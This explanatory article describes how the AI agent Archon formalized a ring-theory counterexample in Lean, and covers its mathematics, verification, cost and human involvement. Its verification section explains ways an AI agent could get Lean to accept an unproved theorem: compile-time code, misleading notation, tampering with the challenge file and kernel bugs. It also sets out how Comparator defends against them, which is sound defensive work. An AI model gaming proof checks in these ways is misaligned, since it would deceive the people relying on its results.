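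But T has no maximal N-subring. Every N-subring has fewer than 𝔠 elements, so by the counting argument there is always another element to add. Zorn's lemma does not apply because some chains have no upper bound. The union of a chain may have 𝔠 elements even though each ring in the chain has fewer.

If we dropped the size limit, we could get a maximal ring, but it might fail to meet some prime ideal of T and yet be so large that every candidate t lies in a forbidden coset. We could then not deduce from its maximality that it meets every prime ideal. The recursive construction avoids this problem because each task comes up while the ring is still small. Ju and colleagues similarly say that Zorn's lemma shows that a maximal object exists but gives no control over the intermediate stages.

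Archon also treated "smaller than the continuum" as if it meant "countable". These are the same only if no set is larger than the natural numbers and smaller than the real numbers. This is the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) neither prove nor refute. If it fails, the construction passes through rings with ℵ₁ elements, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable cardinal. These rings are still smaller than the continuum, but a lemma that Archon had proved only for countable rings would not apply to them.

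The mistakes surfaced later in the project, when Archon could not prove the cardinality bounds and the properties it needed at limit stages failed. Ju and colleagues say that Archon found the causes itself and that the source papers do not explicitly warn against either mistake. But Jensen's paper does contain clues. In the lemma about meeting a prime ideal, Jensen cites one of Loepp's results "if R is countable" and another if it is not, and notes in a later proof that Loepp defines the family of N-subrings recursively. Archon had both papers in its reference folder, so a closer reading might have prevented the mistakes.

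### The repair

Archon replaced Zorn's lemma with well-founded recursion. Lean accepts this form of recursion when each step refers only to smaller inputs and no infinite descending sequence of inputs exists. The ordinals contain no such sequence. Archon also replaced the countability assumptions with arithmetic for arbitrary infinite cardinals. The whole repair took several sessions.

A recursive definition that produced only the rings would not be enough. The next step works only for an N-subring, so Lean needs a proof that the current ring is one before it can define the next. At a limit stage, Lean also needs a proof that the earlier rings form an increasing chain. Archon therefore designed a record that combines each ring with the facts about it. In outline, and with invented names, such a record could contain:

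```text
stage α
  ring          a subring of T
  n_subring     proof that it is an N-subring
  predecessor   the stage it extends
  extension     proof that it extends that stage correctly
  size          proof that |ring| ≤ max(ℵ₀, |{γ ≤ α}|)
  closed        the closure properties of its ideals
```

The expression |{γ ≤ α}| is the number of stages up to and including α. The bound holds at the start because F is countable. It still holds after a successor step because completing one task and closing up the ideals leaves a countable ring countable and does not change the cardinality of an uncountable one. At a limit, the ring is a union of |α| rings, each with at most max(ℵ₀, |α|) elements, and the product of these two cardinals is again at most max(ℵ₀, |α|).

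The explicit bound is needed because the ring at a limit stage could otherwise reach size 𝔠 too early, even if every previous ring was smaller. It is consistent with ZFC that a set with 𝔠 elements is the union of just ℵ₁ smaller sets. With the bound, the ring at a limit stage stays smaller than 𝔠, because every stage on the list has fewer than 𝔠 predecessors. Under the continuum hypothesis the problem would not arise, since each stage would have only countably many predecessors and a countable union of countable sets is countable.

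The new design also separated the algebra from the recursion. `TransfiniteUnion.lean` contains the proofs that unions preserve unique factorization, the conditions on primes and the cardinality bounds, while `Adjoin` and `CloseUp` cover single extensions. Archon could therefore prove a lemma about one extension without reasoning about the whole transfinite sequence.

### Unique factorization in the intersection

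The ring B that closes up an ideal still had to be a UFD. Heitmann proves this in Lemma 4 using Krull domains. A Krull domain is an intersection of discrete valuation rings inside its field of fractions, where every nonzero element is invertible in all but finitely many of them. Each valuation ring measures how often an element is divisible by a particular height-one prime ideal, much as we count the factors of 5 in a fraction.

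Every UFD is a Krull domain, and a Krull domain is a UFD exactly when all its height-one primes are principal. T is a Krull domain but not a UFD, because its height-one prime Q is not principal. Heitmann proves that the intersection is a Krull domain and then examines its height-one primes.

Mathlib lacked Krull domains, so Archon instead used Kaplansky's criterion, by which a domain is a UFD if and only if each of its nonzero prime ideals contains a prime element (PlanetMath, *equivalent definitions for UFD*).

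To prove the harder direction, call an element good if it is a product of primes and an invertible element. If a product is good, so are its factors. Now suppose that some nonzero element a is not good. Then no multiple of a is good either. Among the ideals that contain a but no good element, choose a maximal one. This ideal is prime but contains no prime element, which contradicts the assumption. Zorn's lemma is enough to choose the ideal because any maximal ideal of this kind will do.

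Ju and colleagues do not describe how Archon applied the criterion to B, but the following argument works. Let B₁ be R[x₁, 1/y₂] and let B₂ be R[x₂, 1/y₁]. Neither x₁ nor x₂ satisfies a nonzero polynomial equation over R, so both rings are polynomial rings with some elements inverted, and therefore UFDs. Since c = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, B₁ and B₂ become the same ring when we invert both y₁ and y₂, so inverting y₂ in B gives B₁ and inverting y₁ gives B₂.

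The prime factors of y₁ and y₂ in R remain prime in B. Let p be a prime factor of y₁, and suppose that p divides a product uv in B. Since y₁ and y₂ have no common factor, p is still prime in B₁, so it divides u or v in B₁, say u. Then u/p lies in B₁. It also lies in B₂, where p is invertible, so it lies in B. The same argument works for prime factors of y₂, with B₁ and B₂ exchanged.

Let J be a nonzero prime ideal of B. If J contains y₁ or y₂, it contains one of their prime factors, which is the prime element we need. Otherwise, inverting y₂ turns J into a nonzero prime ideal of B₁. Because B₁ is a UFD, this ideal contains a prime element. Multiplying that element by a power of y₂, which is invertible in B₁, gives an element b of J that is still prime in B₁.

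The element b may not be prime in B, because prime factors of y₂ may divide it. They can divide it only finitely many times, since they are also primes in B₂, a UFD that contains B. We divide them all out to get an element b′, which still lies in J because J is prime and contains no factor of y₂.

To see that b′ is prime in B, suppose it divides uv in B. In B₁, it divides one of the factors, say u, so y₂ᵏu = b′w for some k and some w in B. Every prime factor of y₂ divides the right-hand side but not b′, so it divides w. We cancel these factors one at a time until b′ divides u in B. Thus J contains a prime element, and by Kaplansky's criterion B is a UFD. Inverting the elements outside M preserves unique factorization.

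This argument replaces the valuations with division inside two known UFDs. It needs only Kaplansky's criterion, using the easy direction for B₁ and the harder one for B. The easy direction appears in *Unique factorization and ascending chain condition on ideals*, a page of Mathlib's documentation.

The harder direction was also available in Mathlib. In *Formalizing Kaplansky's criterion*, Uthaiwat (2023) asked how best to submit a Lean proof of the criterion to Mathlib. The reply to Mayer gives the theorem's name, `UniqueFactorizationMonoid.iff_exists_prime_mem_of_isPrime`. Archon could have found it by searching Mathlib for ways to prove that a ring is a UFD, but Ju and colleagues do not say whether it did.

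They present this as the discovery of an alternative strategy. Archon did depart from Heitmann's proof, but the criterion it used was a known theorem, very likely already in Archon's main library. An experienced Lean author who found no Krull domains in Mathlib would also look for another test of unique factorization. This is better evidence that Archon can adapt a proof to the available library than that it can find new mathematics.

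### The part of Jensen's corollary in Lean

The final theorem of the `Jensen` folder, `jensen_special_case`, covers only the cone ring T with P = (0), not the whole corollary. According to Ju and colleagues, Archon built a general construction and then applied it to T in `Application.lean`, so some lemmas may be useful for other rings. Formalizing the full corollary would still require proving the converse and ensuring that the chosen ideal P contains no nonzero element of the growing ring, a condition that holds automatically when P is zero.

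## Checking that the Lean proof proves the right statement

To accept Archon's final result, `main_theorem`, a reviewer has to confirm that Lean checked a complete proof and that the theorem answers Anderson's question. Neither task requires reading all 19,448 lines.

### Building the project

Lean is released monthly, and volunteers change Mathlib many times a day, so code that compiles on one computer may fail on another. In *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who announce Lean proofs, the Lean community therefore asks first for a complete project, which records the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib it needs. A reviewer can download the project and run `lake build`, which compiles its files and reports any step Lean rejects.

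A Lean project can build successfully even if its final theorem hasn't been fully proved. The build normally covers only the files that the project's root file imports, directly or through other files, so the reviewer has to check that the final theorem is in one of them. Lean also accepts a `sorry` with only a warning. Ju and colleagues report that the whole Anderson project builds without errors.

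### Axioms

The command `#print axioms main_theorem` lists every axiom on which the theorem or any lemma behind it depends. Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom called `sorryAx`, so even a hole in a distant lemma appears in the list. A complete proof should depend on no axioms other than Lean's three standard ones:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: in a quotient by a relation, related elements become equal.
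- `Classical.choice`: we can pick an element from any type that has one.

All three axioms belong to ordinary mathematics. Lean represents a set by its membership condition, so `propext` helps show that two ideals with the same elements are equal. `Quot.sound` underlies quotient rings such as A/aA. `Classical.choice` gives the axiom of choice, which the construction of A needs.

Any other axiom would need an explanation. It could be a theorem that the author assumed. If its name contains `_native`, it could be a sign that the proof relies on running compiled code outside the kernel. Ju and colleagues report that the proof of `main_theorem` uses only the standard axioms.

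### Reading the specification

The team put the two definitions and the final theorem into a separate file of about 30 lines, `Challenge.lean`. The file imports Mathlib's definitions of products of ideals, maximal ideals of local rings, and Noetherian rings. The rest of it reads as follows:

| Lean code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `variable (R : Type*) [CommRing R] [IsLocalRing R]` | Let R be a commutative local ring. |
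| `def IsQuasiComplete : Prop :=` | R is quasi-complete if, |
| `∀ (A : ℕ → Ideal R), Antitone A →` | for every decreasing sequence A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ … of ideals |
| `∀ (k : ℕ), ∃ s,` | and every natural number k, there is an index s |
| `A s ≤ (⨅ n, A n) ⊔ (IsLocalRing.maximalIdeal R) ^ k` | with Aₛ ⊆ (⋂Aₙ) + mᵏ. |
| `def IsWeaklyQuasiComplete : Prop :=` | R is weakly quasi-complete if, |
| `Antitone A → (⨅ n, A n) = ⊥ →` | for every decreasing sequence with ⋂Aₙ = 0 |
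| `∀ (k : ℕ), ∃ s,` | and every k, there is an index s |
| `A s ≤ (IsLocalRing.maximalIdeal R) ^ k` | with Aₛ ⊆ mᵏ. |
| `∃ (R : Type) (_ : CommRing R) (_ : IsLocalRing R)` | Theorem: there is a commutative local ring R |
| `(_ : IsNoetherianRing R),` | that is Noetherian |
| `IsWeaklyQuasiComplete R ∧ ¬ IsQuasiComplete R` | and weakly quasi-complete, but not quasi-complete. |

Mathlib orders ideals by inclusion, so I ≤ J means that I is contained in J, and I ⊔ J is the smallest ideal that contains both, which is their sum.

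The definitions differ from Anderson's in small ways that do not affect the theorem. The sequence starts at A₀ instead of A₁, which only changes the numbering. Lean's natural numbers include k = 0, but the condition always holds there because m⁰ is the whole ring. Anderson's question is about Noetherian rings, while the definitions cover any local ring and the theorem adds the Noetherian condition. `Type` places R in Lean's lowest universe of ordinary mathematical objects, which also contains the complex numbers.

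A slightly larger change would let Lean accept a short proof that doesn't answer Anderson's question. If the first definition left out mᵏ, some Aₛ would have to lie in the intersection itself. The ring of fractions with denominators not divisible by 5 would then satisfy `main_theorem`. It is weakly quasi-complete, but it would fail the changed definition because the powers of its maximal ideal have intersection zero and none of them is zero.

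A reader who accepts the specification can skip the other 19,000 lines because they do not affect what the theorem means. A mistaken definition in those lines can make the proof fail, but it cannot make a false theorem provable. For example, if Archon had defined N-subrings differently from Jensen, its lemmas about them would describe different objects, but `main_theorem` would still be true if the kernel accepted the whole proof.

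The specification requires only that some ring exist, though, and does not mention T, completions or unique factorization. To confirm that the counterexample is a UFD with completion T, or that `jensen_special_case` is a case of Jensen's corollary, a reader would also have to check those statements and the definitions they use.

### How Comparator works

The argument above assumes that the project proves the theorem in `Challenge.lean` and not a similar one. Ju and colleagues checked this with Comparator, a tool that compares a trusted challenge file with a solution from someone who might be trying to cheat. According to its documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the tool works in five steps:

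1. It compiles the challenge in a sandbox, which restricts the files that running code can change, and exports the result.
2. It does the same with the solution.
3. It compares every definition behind the theorem's statement in the two exports.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It runs the exported solution through the kernel again.

The third step would catch a definition of quasi-completeness that omits mᵏ. It also catches misleading notation. Lean lets a project redefine symbols, so a line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem could express something much weaker. Comparator compares the underlying definitions, which do not depend on the notation.

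The sandbox and the second kernel check guard against code that tampers with the verification. A Lean file can contain programs that run during compilation, which could add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. The build and the list of axioms might still look fine. Comparator exports the proof and checks it outside the sandbox, where the solution's code no longer runs.

These precautions make sense even though the project showed no sign of cheating, because an AI agent whose task is to get Lean to accept a file could find a way to do so without proving the theorem. Lean's developers class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", along with deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommend checking all such proofs with Comparator in *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of The Lean Language Reference.

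### Limits of the check

A reviewer of the Anderson project relies on the challenge file and everything it imports, including Mathlib's definitions, so these have to be trustworthy. For example, in Mathlib, a ring is local if 0 and 1 are different and, whenever two elements add up to 1, at least one of them has an inverse. For commutative rings, this is equivalent to having exactly one maximal ideal.

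Comparator also assumes that nobody has compiled the solution on the same computer before, because the solution's code could have altered the challenge file. Archon had compiled parts of its project repeatedly for a week, and Ju and colleagues do not say whether they ran the final check on a fresh computer.

Lean users discussed this assumption after Jason Rute asked about their experience with the tool in *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025). Boris Alexeev, who had worked on AI proofs of problems posed by Paul Erdős, objected that people compile a proof many times while writing it. Rute replied that the check was still worthwhile, even with a challenge file written after the proof, because the rule protects only against very sophisticated attacks. Running Comparator on a fresh copy of the project avoids most of the risk, and anyone can do this because the code is public.

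The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two that a malicious program could use to prove any statement, including false ones. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect the recommended Comparator check, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

The second bug, which Ramana Kumar discovered, did affect Comparator. Comparator can also use nanoda, a separately developed kernel that did not have this bug. But according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the Lean bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. By then, nanoda's bug had also been fixed.

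The Anderson check was run before these fixes, and Ju and colleagues do not mention a second kernel. An ordinary algebra proof is very unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, so there is little reason to doubt the result. Still, a new check would be stronger. Lean now comes with five kernels, and `lake comparator --paranoid` checks a proof with several of them.

Comparator was new when the team used it. In October 2025, leanprover's *Comparator* (2025) still warned that nobody had independently tested the tool's resistance to malicious input. Two months later, neither Alexeev nor the team behind Seed-Prover, ByteDance's theorem-proving system, had used it.

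Comparator has since become a standard tool. Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, lists the launch of both Comparator and a public leaderboard for AI formalization in June 2026. According to Lean FRO, the leaderboard accepts a solution only if it passes Comparator. By early September, the top entry, Axiom Prover, had solved 264 problems, according to the published standings.

### Questions for people

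No tool can confirm that the definitions match what Anderson meant. When a theorem's statement is not already in Mathlib, the Lean community wants a Lean expert to confirm that it matches the claim. Ju and colleagues say that a person reviewed the specification, but they don't say who wrote or reviewed it. The published definitions are short enough for outsiders to check them against Anderson's question too.

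The project also tests the definitions, because Archon used them to prove Chevalley's theorem and Anderson's three criteria. A wrong definition would probably make at least one of these known results false. For example, if mᵏ were missing, CX would be complete but not quasi-complete, so Archon could not have proved Chevalley's theorem.

Lean also cannot check whether Anderson's question was still open. Ju and colleagues treat it as open based on the published problem list and the later literature. But the ring in GPT-5.4 Pro's answer comes from a book that Nagata published in 1962, long before Anderson asked the question. Someone may already have noticed that the ring leads to a counterexample but not published this prominently. An earlier answer would make the result less novel but would not affect the correctness of the proof.

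### Independent checks

No one appears to have published an independent rebuild of the Anderson project or a detailed review of its code by an outside Lean expert. Shiji Lyu verified the informal proof that the answer is negative, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached the same conclusion using a different ring. This supports the answer, but only a rebuild could confirm that the Lean project passes the team's checks.

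Other AI formalizations have had such checks. *ErdosUnitDistanceComparator*, listed in Lean's package index, Reservoir, uses Comparator to independently check Levent Alpöge's disproof of a conjecture about unit distances. In April 2026, *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) described VibeRegistry, which rechecks outside projects with Comparator and a similar tool, SafeVerify. Experts can also use VibeRegistry to approve the formal statements.

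In August, the Lean developer Kim Morrison launched Palomar, a registry of Lean-verified mathematics. In *Palomar*, a post on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao explained that non-experts in Lean find it hard to tell whether a project proves what its authors claim. Palomar's submission template includes a short `Challenge.lean` for readers and a file that records the authors, the use of automation and any reviews. The Anderson project already has a short `Challenge.lean`.

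### Correct code and reusable code

Passing these checks does not make the code useful to other Lean authors. Ju and colleagues trace much of the code's length to `have` statements, which record intermediate facts one at a time. The earlier theorem about even numbers would look like this in that style:

```lean
theorem even_square (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (n * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  have h1 : n * n = (k + k) * n := by rw [hk]
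  have h2 : (k + k) * n = k * n + k * n := by ring
  exact ⟨k * n, h1.trans h2⟩
```

This proof is as correct as the one-line `exact h.mul_right n`, but it reproves a result already in Mathlib. In a proof of several hundred lines, reproving such results makes the main idea hard to find and the code harder to repair when Mathlib changes.

People often complain about long proofs in AI formalizations. When the company Math, Inc. presented a formal proof of a strong version of the prime number theorem, Matthew Ballard commented on its "monster proof bodies" in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, a thread that Poiroux (2025) had opened.

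Lean authors use names to find and apply theorems. For example, they can write `h.mul_right n` when `h` is a proof that a number is even, because Mathlib's theorem is called `Even.mul_right`. Archon does not consistently choose names that allow this dot notation. It also uses abbreviations such as `wqc` for "weakly quasi-complete", where a Mathlib name would normally spell out the property. Some of its theorems are stated in a different form than Mathlib would use, so even a correct lemma may be hard to use in another proof.

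Ju and colleagues do not report contributing any part of the project to Mathlib. Anderson's criteria and Chevalley's theorem apply to whole classes of rings, so they look like better candidates for Mathlib than the many lemmas about T.

The project could also be useful outside Mathlib. It will still compile with the Lean and Mathlib versions it specifies, but it will need maintenance to work with newer ones. Lean Pool, an archive of completed formalizations by people and AI, maintains the projects it accepts without merging them into one library. In Tau Ceti, AI contributors instead write a single library under human direction, emphasizing general, reusable results. Archon's code would need much less rewriting for Lean Pool than for a library like Tau Ceti.

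## Time, cost and human help

Archon wrote the Anderson project in about 80 hours of runtime within one week. Ju and colleagues ran it on three subscriptions to Claude's Max plan, which cost $200 a month each. Each account used about 70% of its weekly quota.

The 80 hours cover only the formalization. Rethlas had already found the informal proof in about 45 minutes, although the article on Peking University's website gives 80 hours as the time the system took to solve Anderson's problem. "Runtime" probably means the hours during which Archon was working. If Ju and colleagues instead added up the hours of agents that worked in parallel, Archon finished in less than 80 hours.

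### Comparison with human experts

Archon wrote 19,448 lines in 80 hours, or about 243 lines an hour. After interviewing Mathlib contributors, Ju and colleagues estimate that an experienced formalization expert writes 150 to 250 lines of Lean a day, about as many as Archon wrote in an hour. At the expert's rate, the project would take one person between 78 and 130 working days, or about four to six months.

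But the estimate counts every line as the same amount of work, and Archon's proofs are long. For example, the theorem about even numbers takes one line with the right Mathlib lemma and four in Archon's style, so the longer proof counts as four times as much work. If an expert could write the whole project in half as many lines, the estimate would fall to between 39 and 65 days.

The expert rate may also reflect work that Archon did not do. People who write for Mathlib look for general statements, follow naming conventions and answer reviewers, which lowers their daily line count. An expert who only wanted to settle Anderson's question might have looked for a proof that is easier to formalize, such as one using Nagata's ring, which avoids Jensen's construction.

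But an expert would probably have worked more slowly per line on this project than on most, because they would have had to study three technical papers and reconstruct a transfinite recursion whose details the papers omit. Several months is therefore a plausible estimate, but the true figure could easily fall outside the range of 78 to 130 days.

### What the run cost

Ju and colleagues do not give a total cost in dollars. We can estimate it from the price of the subscriptions, or from what the same amount of computing would cost through Anthropic's API, which charges for each call to a model.

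A $200 monthly subscription costs about $46 a week, so three accounts that each used 70% of a week's quota used about $97 worth of subscription. This assumes that the team had other uses for the rest of the month. Someone who bought three subscriptions only for this project would pay $600.

The FirstProof trials cost $24 to $25 an hour in API fees. At that rate, 80 hours would cost $1,920 to $2,000. This assumes that the Anderson project used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and used it as heavily. It may have used the model more heavily, because the team had added the Review Agent since the trials and a larger project lets more agents work at once.

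The API estimate is about 20 times the subscription estimate because the same model costs much more through the API. Together, the three accounts used 2.1 weekly quotas. If both estimates are right, each $46 quota covered more than $900 of API calls.

Neither estimate includes Rethlas, any calls to Gemini, the team's own time or the development of Archon. Even so, the run was much cheaper than expert work. Even if the lower estimate of 78 days were ten times too high and an expert could finish in about eight days, the expert would have to charge less than $250 a day to cost less than Archon's API price of $2,000.

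### What people contributed

Ju and colleagues write that they formalized the proof with "essentially no human intervention". They call the process fully autonomous and say that the only intervention was to download paywalled papers and put them in the project's folder. Their reason for not counting this as real help is that the operator did not have to make any mathematical judgment.The claim describes what happened while Archon was running. People also contributed before and after the run:

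| Contribution | Stage | Mathematical judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing Anderson's question and writing the problem statement for Rethlas | Before the informal proof | Yes |
| Preparing the reference papers, with the agent's help | Before the formalization | Some, in deciding which papers matter |
| Writing Archon's prompts and skills | Before the formalization | Some, in deciding how Archon should approach a proof |
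| Downloading paywalled papers | During the formalization | No |
| Reviewing the 30-line specification | For the final check | Yes |

The second row comes from a general description of how Archon projects begin, in which human experts prepare the references. This seems to conflict with the statement that the operator only downloaded papers, unless the team does not count preparing references as intervention or Archon chose the papers itself in this case. It could have found them by following the citations in Rethlas's proof and in Jensen's paper.

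The prompts are harder to assess because they included an instruction for the Plan Agent to follow references "deemed trustworthy", and Ju and colleagues do not say who decided which references were trustworthy for the Anderson project. If a person decided that Archon should follow Jensen's construction closely, that was a mathematical decision, though a modest one.

The specification review required mathematical judgment, because the reviewer had to decide whether the Lean definitions match Anderson's. In their conclusion, Ju and colleagues describe the human role as "primarily verifying the semantic correctness of statements". They also say the system needs only one or two people with a mathematical background and almost no expertise in formalization.

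The claim of autonomy is therefore reasonable if it means that nobody supplied mathematics or Lean code while Archon was working, but not if it covers the whole process from choosing a question to accepting the answer. The article on Peking University's website makes a stronger claim than the team does, saying that the system worked "without any human intervention", although it also quotes the preprint's more careful wording.

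Outsiders cannot confirm from the finished code that nobody gave Archon hints. According to frenzymath's documentation for version 0.2.0, users can guide a run by editing the prompts, writing a comment in a Lean file for the agent working on it, or putting a hint in `USER_HINTS.md`. A comment stays in the code until someone deletes it, but the Plan Agent clears the hints file after reading it. If the Anderson run had the same features, a reader would need its session logs to rule out hints of this kind. There is no sign that the team gave any, and it reports the one-sentence hint it gave in the FirstProof trials.

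### The blueprint experiment

Ju and colleagues also tested whether mathematical advice would have made Archon faster. Near the end of the project, when three proof obligations remained, they saved the project's state and continued from it in two branches. In one, a human supervisor gave Archon a detailed written proof, which the team calls a blueprint, and told Archon to consult it. In the other, Archon continued alone.

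All three obligations concerned the ring B that closes up an ideal in Jensen's construction. B is the intersection of B₁ = R[x₁, 1/y₂] and B₂ = R[x₂, 1/y₁], where c = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂. Archon still had to prove that B is a UFD.

The supervisor proposed a proof that uses Krull domains, as Heitmann's does:

1. B₁ and B₂ are UFDs and therefore Krull domains, so their intersection B is a Krull domain.
2. The prime factors of y₁ and y₂ in R are still prime in B.
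3. Inverting y₁ and y₂ in B gives the polynomial ring R[x₁] with the same two elements inverted, because the equation for c expresses x₂ in terms of x₁. This ring is a UFD.
4. To factor an element of B, first factor it in the larger ring from step 3. Then adjust the factors by powers of the primes from step 2 so that they lie in B. Only finitely many such powers can divide the element, because B is a Krull domain.

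The last step is a version of Nagata's lemma, which lets one deduce unique factorization in a ring from unique factorization in a larger one.

The supervisor also suggested a definition of Krull domains for Lean, but it is too broad. Under this definition, a ring is a Krull domain if it is the intersection of all the valuation rings in its field of fractions that contain it. (A valuation ring contains f or 1/f for every nonzero f in the field.) This condition describes integrally closed domains, many of which are not Krull domains.

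One example is the union described earlier, of polynomial rings in X, its square root, its fourth root and so on. It satisfies the suggested definition, but X can be factored indefinitely there, which is impossible in a Krull domain. The definition leaves out the finiteness condition on the valuation rings. Step 4 needs this condition, so Archon could not have completed the proof from that definition alone.

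Archon had already started a proof based on Kaplansky's criterion and continued with it in both branches instead of following this route. It took from the blueprint only observations and lemmas useful for its own approach. Ju and colleagues do not list them, but steps 2 and 3 would help with either proof.

| | With the blueprint | Without the blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1 | 2 |
| Time to finish | 2 hours 12 minutes | 3 hours 43 minutes |

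The unguided branch took 69% longer. Put the other way, the branch with the blueprint took 41% less time.

Ju and colleagues conclude that mathematical guidance can meaningfully reduce the time Archon needs. Their result is consistent with this, but they ran each branch only once. A language model can take different paths from the same starting point, so two unguided runs might also have differed by an hour and a half. They would need several runs of each branch to separate the effect of the blueprint from chance.

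Even if the whole difference came from the blueprint, it saved Archon only 91 minutes, about 2% of the 80-hour run. At the API rate from the FirstProof trials, that is worth less than $40. The supervisor may well have spent more than 91 minutes writing the blueprint.

The experiment also came too late to test early advice on strategy, the most valuable kind. Archon already had a working strategy and only three obligations left. Its most time-consuming known mistake was the earlier attempt to build A with Zorn's lemma, which took several sessions to repair. A short warning at that stage might have saved much more time than a detailed proof near the end. In the FirstProof trials, one sentence of advice got Archon past a step that had stopped it for a long time.

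### Other formalizations

When the team published its preprint in April 2026, several AI systems had formalized research mathematics, often with more human help than Archon received. According to Ju and colleagues, two experts worked with Numina-Lean-Agent to formalize the Brascamp–Lieb theorem, a result about integrals. In another project, one mathematician guided an agent for ten days while it formalized a result in mathematical physics.

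The largest of these earlier projects was by Gauss, an agent from Math, Inc. It produced about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify proofs about the densest packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. The press covered the 24-dimensional proof in March 2026, according to a timeline on Lean's website. For dimension 8, Gauss started from a blueprint that people had prepared, but for dimension 24 it worked from the original paper. Gauss had needed more help in 2025, when it formalized the strong version of the prime number theorem. People wrote the blueprint for that project and, according to Poiroux, refined it when the agent struggled.

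Archon's run on Anderson's question was much smaller than the sphere packing project, but it needed no human-written plan. Archon had an informal proof from Rethlas and worked out the structure of Jensen's construction from the papers.

Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem came four months later, and people played a similar role in it. The run lasted from 7 to 17 August, and Anthropic published the result in September. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics or Lean code people wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the theorem. They also gave instructions about priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon." Besides Mathlib, the agents built on 106 files they adapted from two human-led projects on the same theorem.

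Dozens of agents wrote about 49,000 lines an hour for Fermat's Last Theorem, roughly 200 times Archon's rate. They used about six billion output tokens (the short pieces of text that a model generates) from an internal Anthropic model stronger than the one Archon probably used. The line count also exaggerates the difference in output, because about 2.5 million of the 13 million lines are automatically generated boilerplate. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude found that about a fifth of all lines in the proof files are exact copies of code elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

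The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is an even clearer example of how little a line count can mean. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude that was 17 million lines of Lean. Five days later, a version with only 76,000 lines appeared. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that computer checks confirmed both versions. People had a larger mathematical role in this project than in Archon's, because Alpöge guided the approach until near the end. The project also required new mathematics, whereas Archon and the agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem started from known proofs.

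The following table applies Ju and colleagues' rate of 150 to 250 lines a day to each project, assuming 250 working days a year:

| Formalization | Lines of Lean | Implied time for one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson's question | 19,448 | 4–6 months |
| Riemann hypothesis, shorter version | 76,000 | 1–2 years |
| Sphere packing | About 200,000 | 3–5 years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 210–350 years |
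| Riemann hypothesis, first version | 17 million | 270–450 years |

The two Riemann hypothesis versions prove the same theorem, but the estimates differ by a factor of more than 200. Archon's code is unlikely to shrink nearly as much, because it has far fewer lines and one set of files for each part of the argument. Still, any unnecessary lines would make the rate less informative.

For Fermat's Last Theorem, the planned length of a human project is also evidence of the effort required. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, according to The Next Web, which also reports that he compiled and checked Anthropic's proof himself. The funded phase of his project aims only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s. Nobody had made a comparable plan to formalize an answer to Anderson's question, so the estimate of several months is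 based only on the line count.

A smaller experiment by Anthropic had the budget closest to Archon's. Its researchers used three personal Max plans to run Claude agents, which formalized Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents finished in three days. Archon used the same number of subscriptions for a week, but the theorems differ too much to tell from these times which system is faster.
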